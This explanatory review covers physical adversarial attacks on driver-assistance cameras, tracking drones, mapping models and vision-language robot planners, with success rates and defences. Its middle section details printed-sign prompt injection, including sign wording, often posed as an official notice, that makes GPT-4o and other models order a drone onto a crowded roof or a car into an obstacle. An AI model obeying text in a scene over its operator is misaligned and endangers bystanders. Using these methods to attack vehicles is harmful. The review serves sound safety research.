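The paper estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. It counts all sales of the five brands, including the one it didn't test, and treats a single model as representative of everything its brand sells. The estimate shows that the cars were popular, but not that a third of the market would react the same way. The researchers told the makers of all four cars about the results. Their agreement with the makers keeps the cars anonymous, so owners of the five models can't find out whether theirs is the one that missed the stop sign.

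### Signs that stay in memory

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is hidden. They parked a car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. In every trial, Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there until they had passed its location. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking also carries a detection over from one frame to the next, but typically drops it after three seconds at most.

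With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could store it. An attacker who wants the car to register a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose that a car sees a sign in 20 frames and that a single correct frame is enough to store it. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance of hiding it in all 20 is

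$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. Now suppose that a false sign registers in only 10% of frames. The chance that it registers at least once in 20 is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

or about 88%. An attack that looks excellent frame by frame usually fails over the whole drive, and one that looks feeble usually succeeds.

Real frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames show the same sign at almost the same distance and in almost the same light, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If each attack worked in either all 20 frames or none, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10%. Real drives fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

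Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by counting stretches of road instead of frames. If a car travelling at speed $v$ needs a time $t$ to store a sign, and can see the sign from a distance $d$, then the approach contains $m=d/(vt)$ stretches in which it could do so. The researchers measure success rates in $n$ equal distance ranges and combine them as follows:

$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{\,m/n}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^{m/n}$$

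Here $h_i$ is the share of frames in range $i$ in which the attack hides the real sign, and $a_i$ is the share in which a false sign registers. SysHA estimates the chance that the real sign stays hidden for the whole approach, and SysAA estimates the chance that the false sign registers at least once.

For example, the RP2 stickers hid a stop sign in 41.8% of frames at 0 to 5 metres when tested on the detector that the attackers had used to compute them. The rates in the next five 5-metre ranges were 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%, which gives an average of 56.8% across all six. But a car that drives at 10 metres per second and needs half a second to store a sign has one chance to do so in each range. The stickers must therefore hide the sign in all six ranges, and the product of the six rates is 0.65%. The attack is likely to fail between 5 and 10 metres, however well it works from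 farther away.

One second was enough for the cars to store a sign, but the researchers didn't determine the shortest time needed. They therefore estimated the attacks' success rates per drive by averaging over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and over three driving speeds. The estimate for RP2 was 6.6%. SIB's success rate fell from 87.1% of frames to an estimated 45.1% of drives, and FTE's fell from 47.5% to 5.2%. On six models that the attackers had not used in their calculations, the average for the three methods fell from 39.1% of frames to 12.6% of drives.

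The same calculation favors attacks that create false signs. When SIB patterns were transferred to other models, the estimated success rate was 64.2% for making a false stop sign register and 12.4% for hiding a real one. The original SIB paper also nested a smaller pattern inside the main one for close range, which raised success per frame by 22%. Over a whole approach, this raised the estimate only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern almost always registered at some point.

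Grouping similar frames makes these estimates more realistic than the calculation with 20 frames, but they still treat each stretch of road as independent of the next. Memory also can't explain all of the results on the roof. Car 1 had no memory of stop signs, and no attack fooled it. Car 2 remembered stop signs for at least a minute, but two patterns still hid the stop sign from it, presumably because they worked throughout the car's approach. Wang and colleagues offer possible reasons for Car 2's weakness, such as an older model or a setting meant to reduce false alarms, but they couldn't inspect the software to check. They also tested only hiding attacks on the cars. Their claim that false signs are easier to plant than real ones are to hide comes from a calculation, though earlier demonstrations on commercial cars suggest the same.

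### Stickers, tape and projectors, 2019 to 2020

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how researchers at the Chinese technology company made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane by putting stickers on the road. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, handled broken or covered lane lines well, probably because Tesla had trained it on many such lines, according to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*. But three small stickers were enough to make it detect a false lane. As with signs, it was much easier to make the system accept something false than to make it miss something real.

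Tesla rejected the result as "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. It responded similarly when the Keen Lab team switched on a car's automatic wipers by showing an image on a television in front of the windscreen. Tesla added that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. It pointed to security updates for a separate software flaw that had let the team steer a car with a gamepad, but announced no change to lane recognition.

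A year later, the security company McAfee altered speed limit signs. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports its tests on two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from Mobileye, whose cameras were then in more than 40 million vehicles. The team first used computer-designed stickers to make the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. They then removed stickers one by one, expecting the effect to disappear, but the camera still read 85 when only a short strip of black tape on the digit 3 was left. The cruise control began to accelerate the car towards 85 mph until the driver braked.

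The attack turned out not to need a computed pattern, which makes it easier to carry out, but it works in fewer situations. It depended on the shape of one digit and on an old camera, and it worked only when the driver switched on the cruise control in a particular way that adopted the detected limit. McAfee called the work "highly academic" and, as Fortune (2020) reported, didn't consider it a serious risk to motorists.

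McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye of the problem about five months before publication. Neither planned to fix the existing cameras, but Mobileye said newer versions handled such signs, and a 2020 car with the latest version wasn't fooled by the tape in what McAfee described as very limited testing. Tesla had by then stopped using Mobileye's cameras, and its newest cars didn't appear to read speed signs at all. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quotes Mobileye as saying in its defence that autonomous vehicles will also rely on other data, such as crowdsourced maps.

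Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected "phantoms", images of people, signs or lane lines, in front of a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630 Pro, a driver-assistance unit. The Tesla braked suddenly for a projected person and followed projected lines towards the oncoming lane, according to Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* (2020). The security company Kaspersky says a phantom had to appear for only about 125 milliseconds to fool the Mobileye and 400 to fool the Tesla. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels 2 metres in 125 milliseconds and almost 7 metres in 400.

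Mobileye disputed that an earlier demonstration, which used signs projected from a drone, was an attack on its system. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, the company reserves the word "spoofing" for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise. A person can read a projected speed sign, so on this view the camera worked as intended. The argument is sound for the camera, but the same report notes that a sign shown for a tenth of a second could fool the system while many people would miss it. A driver who missed the sign couldn't tell why the car had reacted.

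WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that Tesla again said Autopilot is meant for "a fully attentive driver". The researchers countered that people don't use it that way. Tesla's answer is partly convincing for attacks that cause a wrong lane change or slow acceleration, because a driver has time to correct the car. It is less convincing for sudden braking with another car close behind, and it doesn't apply to a taxi without a driver.

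### From a missed sign to a broken rule

An earlier study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), tested whether patches that hide stop signs from a detector also make a car run the signs. The researchers filmed full-sized altered signs from a lane, at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. They fed those rates into a driving simulator, where other software tracked the sign, planned the stop and controlled the brakes.

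Five pairings of attack and detector had success rates of up to 71.2% when the detector was tested alone, but none made the simulated car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The main reason was the distance at which the attacks worked. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, so it has to detect the sign from farther away than that. At 15 to 20 metres, one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames.

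The 71.2% rate also overstates the stickers' effect. It comes from testing RP2 on YOLO v2, a detector that couldn't find even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Those distances made up five of the nine ranges in the average, so they contributed about 56 of the 71 percentage points regardless of the stickers. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The stickers lowered detection only within 10 metres, where a car travelling at 30 miles per hour can no longer stop in time.

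The same researchers then built patches that did cause violations, so the study does not show that cars are safe from such attacks. Earlier attackers had given all sign sizes equal weight when computing their patterns. As a car approaches, a sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s=fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$, so the sign looks small in far more frames than it looks large. The researchers accounted for this in the new patches and focused on the distances at which the car still has time to brake. Violation rates rose by about 70 percentage points on average, to between 10% and 100% depending on the attack and speed.

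Wang and colleagues also found that an attack's success depends on the settings of the rest of the system. At 35 miles per hour, the original FTE patch caused violations in 50% of runs when the tracker dropped a sign after five missed frames and the car braked gently, but in none when it braked hard. The finding for stop signs does not hold for pedestrians. With a shirt pattern that an earlier group designed to hide its wearer, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and in about 82% after the redesign. The evidence on pedestrians is weaker because the researchers digitally added the shirt pattern to recorded footage instead of filming a person in a printed shirt.

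The later test on commercial cars didn't include the redesigned stop sign patches, since nobody had shown that they transfer to other models. The simulated trackers also dropped a sign after 5 to 40 missed frames, while Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept one in memory for at least a minute.

Other safety functions can also keep an error from causing an accident. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) simulates several of them to measure how far they limit such attacks. Errors lead to accidents differently in many newer driving systems, which plan a route directly from camera images, with no separate list of signs and obstacles to check. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on such planners in simulation. On one recorded drive, the collision rate of two planners doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%. For one of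 them, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never made the cars leave the road or drive the wrong way, so a test that counted only departures from the road would not have detected these collisions.

This newer work uses simulators and research platforms. So did *Beyond Crash*, which tried to lead a car to a destination the attacker chose by putting patches on the vehicle in front. The newest cars in the rooftop measurement date from 2024, so few public measurements cover the driving systems on sale in late 2026.

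### Drones that follow a person

Many consumer drones can film a person while keeping a constant distance. The drone's software draws a box around the person in the camera image and steers the drone to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as moving away and flies the drone closer. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited this with a printed umbrella. When the person being followed opens it towards the drone, the tracker locks on to a small part of the pattern, so the box shrinks and the drone approaches.

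The team tested three drones on sale, flying each ten times, without access to their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never close enough to crash. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 are much lighter and follow from about 2 metres. The Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. In one demonstration, the researchers caught the Mini 4 Pro in a net.

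These success rates are higher than those on the four cars, probably partly because the systems are designed differently. Once a car has stored a stop sign, its earlier, correct reading protects it. A drone following a person has to keep updating the box as the person moves, so one wrong box changes where it flies and therefore what it sees next. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones also lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the state of the tracking.

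Only one of the team's umbrellas transferred to the commercial drones, and its pattern looks like a standing person. In tests on recorded video, using the model the team had computed it with, this pattern succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for an umbrella showing an ordinary photograph of the person being followed. The pattern may therefore have worked on the drones as much because it showed the tracker a smaller person as because it was optimised. The computed patterns have an advantage when the person or place changes, because the photograph then does much worse.

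Xie and colleagues also report success rates of 100% for their best patterns against trackers whose details they knew. In those tests, a person carried the drone forward until the tracking box returned to its original size, which showed where the drone would have flown. The commercial tests are stronger evidence, although their success rates are lower. The team informed both manufacturers before publication. They also point out that the attack could help stalking victims escape a stalker's drone, as well as help criminals escape a police drone.

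*Banshee* (2026) used sound to attack a closed-source commercial drone. The sound disturbs the motorised mount that keeps the camera steady, and the resulting movement makes the tracker switch to a different target or lose its target. Averaged over bench tests and hovering flights, the attack switched targets in 79.1% of trials and disabled tracking in 95.5%. It disrupts the camera's stability without changing the scene, but it confirms that keeping a drone's software secret offers limited protection.

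### Has anyone crashed because of one?

None of these studies and news reports attributes a crash on a public road to a deliberate adversarial pattern. According to Vumetric, the Ben-Gurion team said in February 2020 that nobody had yet encountered a phantom attack outside research. A general news search turns up no such crash since then, but it doesn't cover crash databases, regulators' files or court records, so the absence of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

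An investigator could also overlook a phantom attack. Nassi told WIRED that these attacks can be carried out remotely, whereas earlier methods "leave forensic evidence". A sticker, for example, stays on the sign. Without the car's video, a driver's report that the car braked for no reason would look like an ordinary software fault. People who want to stop a driverless car also have simpler means. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that a man in Denver has been placing traffic cones around Waymo taxis.

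## Can printed words on a sign give orders to a robot?

A printed sign can change what a robot does if a vision-language model plans the robot's actions, though how often this works varies greatly between models and tests. Anyone can read the words, unlike a computed pattern that makes a camera misread a stop sign. The model also reads them correctly, but it mistakenly treats them as guidance on what to do. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a model should read only as data.

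### Why a model can take a sign as an instruction

In simplified form, a vision-language model computes

$$y=f_l\big(f_v(I),\,f_t(p)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the camera image and $p$ is the operator's written instruction. The vision encoder $f_v$ turns the image into lists of numbers, and $f_t$ does the same for the instruction. The language model $f_l$ combines the two to produce the answer $y$ in words. If a sign in the image reads "proceed", the encoded image may carry much the same meaning as the word "proceed" typed by the operator, and the formula has no term for who wrote the word.

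Some models give less weight to words in pictures. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports that on GPT-4o, typed attacks were about five times as effective as attacks shown in images, and on Claude they were about twice as effective. On Qwen3-VL and Mistral, the two worked about equally well. Any preference for typed text is therefore learned by particular models, and an attacker can't assume whether a given model has it.

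Words on a sign can mislead a robot in three ways. A false label misidentifies an object, like the word "police" on a civilian car. A false claim describes the scene wrongly, like "safe to land" on a crowded roof. A command tells the robot what to do, like "proceed". A robot that refuses all commands from strangers could still act on the false claim and land on the crowded roof.

According to *QuISE* (2026), Gabriel Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a misleading written label could override the object in the picture for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) traces this weakness to the shared space in which CLIP compares pictures and words, and studies its effects on simulated household robots. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) drew instructions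 on images instead of false labels, and made GPT-4V switch to the attacker's task 15.8% of the time. They found that this attack requires a model that is good at both reading text and following instructions, abilities that developers want to improve.

### CHAI: landing, driving and tracking

In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs on GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one with the attacker's sign on it. The driving task used DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about six camera images and then selects an action such as braking. In the tracking task, a system called CloudTrack searched for a police car from a drone, and the attacker put lettering on a different car.

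The researchers searched for effective signs in two stages. A second language model suggested short phrases, received the results and suggested more. An optimiser then tried combinations of phrases and colours on many images at once, and concentrated on the kinds that worked best. The attacker didn't need access to the target model's weights, but could query the model in advance and knew the written instructions the robot's developer had given it, which is a generous assumption.

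The baseline was SceneTAP, an earlier method that chooses text and its position for one known image and doesn't refine them after a failure. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The last column covers images the researchers hadn't used in the search.

| Task and model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
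| Landing, InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a best tracking rate of 95.5%, but no rate in its results exceeds 92.5%. The figures for InternVL also need correcting for the mistakes it makes without a sign. On the new driving images, it gave the attacker's answer 33.1% of the time without one, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes without a sign, so its results are much stronger evidence.

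Wording mattered more than appearance, but appearance could also make a large difference. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, and signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time. Signs that combined well-chosen words with optimised colours succeeded 72.8% of the time.

Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone acted on the model's answer. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. With a "Safe to land" sign on the hazardous roof, it went there in 92% of runs. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the other roof looked empty but had no explicit indication that it was safe. The model gave more weight to the sign than to the visible absence of obstacles.

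For the physical test, the researchers placed one small robotic car in front of another, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly commanded the rear car to continue in 4.3% of cases. The rate rose to 87.8% with a printed sign on the car in front and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with the sign on the car and 42.1% with the sign beside the route. These percentages measure how often the models gave the wrong command in response to photographs taken under varied conditions, not how often the cars collided.

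In one of these tests, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but the model still output a decision to proceed because the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward". Better obstacle detection would not have prevented this error, since the model had already detected the vehicle.

### What this means for cars on the road

DriveLM gives a general-purpose model far more control than at least one commercial system does. Waymo's driverless taxis use a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), this model works beside a faster network that combines camera, LiDAR and radar data, and both feed the component that plans the car's path. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the vision-language model's output "hints" and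 describes the model as too slow for real-time control. A separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

Text in a scene could still influence such a car. Slides by Waymo's Paul Tsui, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show the vision-language model passing text and explanations, along with numerical data, to the component that produces driving actions. In Waymo's example, the model may prompt the car to turn around because a vehicle is burning ahead, even though the lane is clear. A false warning sign might conceivably have the same effect. The checking layer should reject a path into pedestrians but would probably allow a legal detour.

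Waymo's accounts describe the company's own product and include no tests with deceptive signs. CHAI's success rates can't be used as estimates for these taxis because the attack targeted a different kind of system. Alvaro Cardenas, one of CHAI's researchers, was also talking about the future when he said in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) that he expects vision-language models to play a major role in robots.

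Some robots may be hard to command with a sign because they ignore even their operator's instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models that turn images and instructions directly into movements, and found that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. Such models would probably ignore a stranger's sign too, although the researchers didn't test any signs.

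### One model, four very different results

Three studies from 2026 tested printed text on a wider range of models. Ling, Hu and colleagues, in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested ten models in simulators and six on a ground vehicle with a camera. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Devil in the Lens*, photographed printed instructions through Meta smart glasses and showed the pictures to 12 models. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, placed notes on a robot arm's worktable and asked three models to plan from photographs, but never moved the arm.

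All three studies included GPT-4o, as did CHAI, but the results differ greatly.

| Study | Test | Success on GPT-4o | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Robotic car, sign beside the route | 92.5% | The model gave the attacker's driving command |
| Ling and colleagues | Ground vehicle, navigation | 95% | The attacker's chosen word appeared in the answer |
| Li and colleagues | Smart glasses, 1 metre and 2.5 metres | 26.2% and 0% | A second model judged that the attack had met its aim |
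| Samarakoon and colleagues | Sorting fruit | 27.0% | The planned object and basket matched the attacker's aim |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Under Ling and colleagues' definition, an answer that quoted the attacker's word to reject it would still count as a success. Their attack also depended on large text. In the outdoor simulator, success on GPT-4o fell from 92% when the object carrying the text filled 13% of the image to 8% when it filled 3%. A sign that works on a slow robot beside it may be too small in the image to work on a car, which has to decide from much farther away.

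Newer and larger models weren't consistently safer. In Li and colleagues' test at 1 metre, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on Qwen3-VL-235B, 40.5% on Gemini 3 Flash and 11.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the more resistant models overall, but printed text led it to misjudge a hazard such as stairs in 61.5% of cases. None of these models belongs to the newest generation in late 2026.

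Samarakoon and colleagues give the clearest evidence of which words work. They told the models to put fruit in a blue basket and tested 20 notes meant to change the plan. Plain labels such as "Default fruit basket" failed every time. Notes written as official notices from the system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the researchers phrased the task. On Qwen3-VL-32B, they succeeded in only 6% to 13%. One of the most effective notes falsely stated that the correct basket was out of use, so a false claim could work as well as an open command.

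More detailed instructions from the operator sometimes made the notes more effective. Notes that tried to rewrite the sorting rule never worked when the operator named only the destination, but they succeeded in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini when the operator stated the full rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite.

They also searched the models' explanations for references to the note, and split the success rate into two parts:

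$$P(\text{success})\approx P(\text{mentions note})\times P(\text{complies}\mid\text{mentions note})$$

GPT-4o mentioned the notes 35.1% of the time and complied in 76.7% of those cases, which comes to about 27% of all cases. Qwen3-VL-32B mentioned them 24.2% of the time and complied in 20.7% of those cases, or about 5% of all cases. GPT-4o resisted mostly by not mentioning the notes, and this resistance is fragile because a more noticeable note might remove it.

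### Filtering text without missing real signs

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene reduced attack success from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Asking the same model, in a separate call, whether the plan matched the original command reduced it to 2.9% on Gemini and 4.1% on GPT-4o. Covering all detected text before the model saw the image reduced attack success to zero on every model.

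The last result looks perfect because sorting plastic fruit doesn't require reading. A robot that handles medicines has to read labels, and a car has to obey a temporary "road closed" sign even if its passenger has asked to go straight on. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of deciding which signs to obey with three that all read "turn right". One directs a car around a roadblock, one concerns parking, and one would send the car off a cliff.

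Their tests therefore measured both kinds of error, using agents that edited images or handled household objects. Without a defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that contained only attacks. But it followed only 3.7% of the helpful text, such as a warning not to alter an image. GPT-4o followed 65.0% of the helpful text and 8.0% of the misleading text.

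Chang and colleagues then divided the work among three agents. One extracts the instructions visible in the scene, the second judges whether they should affect the task, and the third makes the plan. GPT-5 then followed 97.0% of the helpful text and still none of the misleading text, while GPT-4o followed 99.0% of the helpful text and 0.7% of the misleading text. Adding only the extracting agent, without the judge, raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading text from 5.5% to 36.0%, presumably because the extra step drew attention to that text.

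These are the best results of any defence that tries to keep useful signs, but the test was fairly easy. Much of the misleading text contained instructions that were unsafe or unrelated to the task, which gave the judging agent a reason to reject it. The agent would have no such reason to reject a forged sign that looks like an ordinary roadworks sign.

Li and colleagues tried to remove only suspicious text. Their filter finds each piece of writing, asks a language model how likely it is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the most suspicious pieces. This reduced the attack's success rate in the hazard test from 100% to 15.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 61.5% to 23.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, which is still high for a blind person relying on the glasses near stairs. A filter that looks for instructions may also miss a false claim written as a plain statement.

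Training could make a model less likely to obey text in a scene, but the evidence so far is mainly about labels. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a vision encoder that accepts instructions and resisted misleading labels significantly better when told to ignore text and name the object. Burbano and colleagues leave training models to resist commands in scenes for future work. The large gap between GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B suggests that such training might help, although nobody has shown what caused the gap.

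Burbano and colleagues also consider accepting instructions only from authenticated people. This could work for a household robot that can recognize the family, but a car has to respond to road workers it has never encountered. They argue that a robot should instead check whether an instruction fits its physical situation and mission. This check could reject "proceed" when another vehicle blocks the way, or "safe to land" when the camera shows people on the roof. It would not catch a forged detour sign if the turn is legal and the road is clear. To detect the forgery, the car would need other information, such as a record of planned roadworks.

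## Can a change at the roadside corrupt maps and training data?

A stored map can help a car reject a forged road sign, but only if the map is accurate. Many developers now build maps from what passing cars record, and a light or printed board at the roadside can distort the map that a single car builds as it drives. Researchers have done little to test whether the error would spread to a map that many cars share. Corrupting a model's training data from the street looks harder, mainly because the attacker doesn't write the labels.

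### How cars draw maps and fleets merge them

Surveying roads for HD maps is expensive, and the maps soon go out of date. In online map construction, a car instead draws a local map while it drives. MapTR, a widely used model, converts images from six cameras around the car into a view from above. It outputs each road edge, lane divider and pedestrian crossing as a chain of points, up to about 30 metres ahead of and behind the car. The planning software then looks for a path that fits these lines. Because the car keeps redrawing the map, an error may last only a few seconds.

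A shared map combines observations from many cars, and an error in it can last for months. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) simulates how a fleet could maintain a shared map of traffic signs. When a car reports a change, the server requests observations from every car that passes through the area. It groups the observations by type of sign, clusters those that are close together, and averages the positions in each cluster.

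Suppose ten cars pass a sign with a limit of 50. If one car misreads it as 80, there are no other reports of an 80 sign nearby, so the server discards the reading as noise. If one car reads the sign correctly but places it 3 metres too far along the road, its report joins the cluster and moves the average by 0.3 metres. But if someone puts up a false sign and all ten cars report it, the server keeps the false sign.

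The simulation covered 33 signs on 1.2 kilometres of road. A score that penalises both missed and invented signs, with 1 as perfect, rose from about 0.75 with five cars to about 0.95 with more than 25. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues conclude that about 30 journeys were enough on this stretch. None of the mapping studies discussed here gives the number of passes a commercial map maker requires. The simulated cars made their mistakes at random, but a sticker on a sign may cause the same mistake in every car.

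A simple majority vote shows why this matters. If each of five cars independently misreads a sign 5% of the time, the chance that at least three of them do so is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{5-k}\approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. If a sticker makes each car misread the sign in the same way 80% of the time, the chance is 94%. With 15 cars, the first figure falls below one in a million and the second rises to 99.6%. Asking for more passes therefore removes random errors but confirms an error that most cars share. It also removes weak attacks, since a sticker that works only 20% of the time would win a vote of 15 cars in about 0.4% of cases. Most of the printed patterns tested on commercial cars never worked at all, so a real but false sign seems a more likely way into a shared map than an adversarial pattern.

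### The bias towards symmetrical roads

At a fork, one edge of the road curves away while the other runs straight on. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* that mapping models tend to draw both edges alike. Without any attack, the models MapTR and VectorMapNet drew 31 and 60 of 100 asymmetrical scenes, respectively, as symmetrical.

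The models infer each road edge partly from the others, which helps when something hides part of an ordinary street. Only about a fifth of the training scenes were asymmetrical, so the training data included far fewer forks and merges than straight roads. If an attacker hides the place where an edge starts to curve, the model may fill the gap by copying the straight edge opposite.

Lou and colleagues corrupted the map either by dazzling the cameras with a flashlight or by putting a printed patch on a roadside board. An attacker can work out where to place the light just by querying the model, but needs the model's weights to compute the patch. One version of the attack removed a turn from the map. The other made the road edge turn too early, so a planned path might cross the real kerb.

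The researchers first simulated the attacks on 100 asymmetrical scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. When they tried to remove turns, MapTR's average precision for road edges, a standard measure of accuracy, fell from 48.9% to 39.9% with the light and 39.0% with the patch. The planner failed to reach at least one of its goals in 44% of scenes with either method, compared with 27% without an attack.

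Making the edge turn early raised the share of scenes with a path across the real road edge from 10% to 27% with the light and to 21% with the patch. Much of the light's effect didn't depend on the symmetry bias. The rate still reached 22% when the researchers tried random positions for the light and kept the best one.

They then tested eight scenes on closed roads, using a car with six cameras. The light removed the turn from the map in all eight scenes and the patch did so in seven, although the model had missed one of the turns without interference. Early turns were harder to cause, and the light succeeded three times and the patch twice. The researchers ran the model on images recorded at one chosen point in each scene, so the tests measured errors in the map, not in driving. In one test, a passing vehicle caused the same mistake by briefly blocking the view of the turn.

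Extra training on asymmetrical scenes reduced the rate of unreachable goals under attack by up to 11 percentage points and the rate of unsafe paths by up to 3 points. Adding LiDAR weakened the attacks but didn't stop them.

Lou and colleagues warn that a car could upload a distorted map and mislead every other car that relies on the shared map. They didn't test this, and their results suggest an obstacle, since the effect fades once the car has passed the light or patch. The same car may then draw the fork correctly. To change the shared map, false versions would have to outnumber correct ones, both within each drive and across many drives.

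### Why a second light helps

Some of the attacks failed even though the light hid the right part of the road. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *TwinIR*, attribute these failures to what they call cross-boundary compensation. A side road has two curved edges, so if a light hides one, the model can still infer the turn from the other.

The attack adds a second light to hide the road edge that reveals the turn, but leaves the straight edge opposite visible because it supports the false map. It uses near-infrared light, which people barely see but some cameras record. In simulation on the same 100 nuScenes scenes, two lights disrupted planning more than one light did for all three models tested.

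| Model | Unreachable goals: no attack | One light | Two lights | Unsafe paths: no attack | One light | Two lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGMap | 26% | 40% | 51% | 13% | 26% | 32% |
| MapTR | 27% | 44% | 55% | 10% | 27% | 30% |
| DAMap | 26% | 41% | 53% | 14% | 25% | 33% |

The second light added 11 to 12 percentage points to the rate of unreachable goals, but only 3 to 8 to the rate of unsafe paths. Using three to five lights reduced map accuracy only slightly further, which fits the explanation that two edges provide most of the evidence for the turn.

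The physical evidence for TwinIR is more limited. Hu and colleagues show examples in which infrared light straightened or shifted a turn on the map of a real test vehicle, but they give no success rate. The vehicle's cameras also had no infrared filter. Many colour cameras have one, and it would probably weaken the attack considerably.

### Shadows, chalk and the missing real cases

Someone might notice an unusual object such as a roadside light. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, searched instead for ordinary-looking changes, such as shadows and wet patches, that mislead MapTR. Their tool, MIRAGE, uses an image generator trained on driving scenes and keeps the layout of the road fixed. It made MapTR miss 57.7% of the road edges it normally detected, compared with 19.2% for a patch based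 on the method of Lou and colleagues. When the aim was to make MapTR detect road edges that didn't exist, MIRAGE added an average of 1.88 per scene, while the patch added none.

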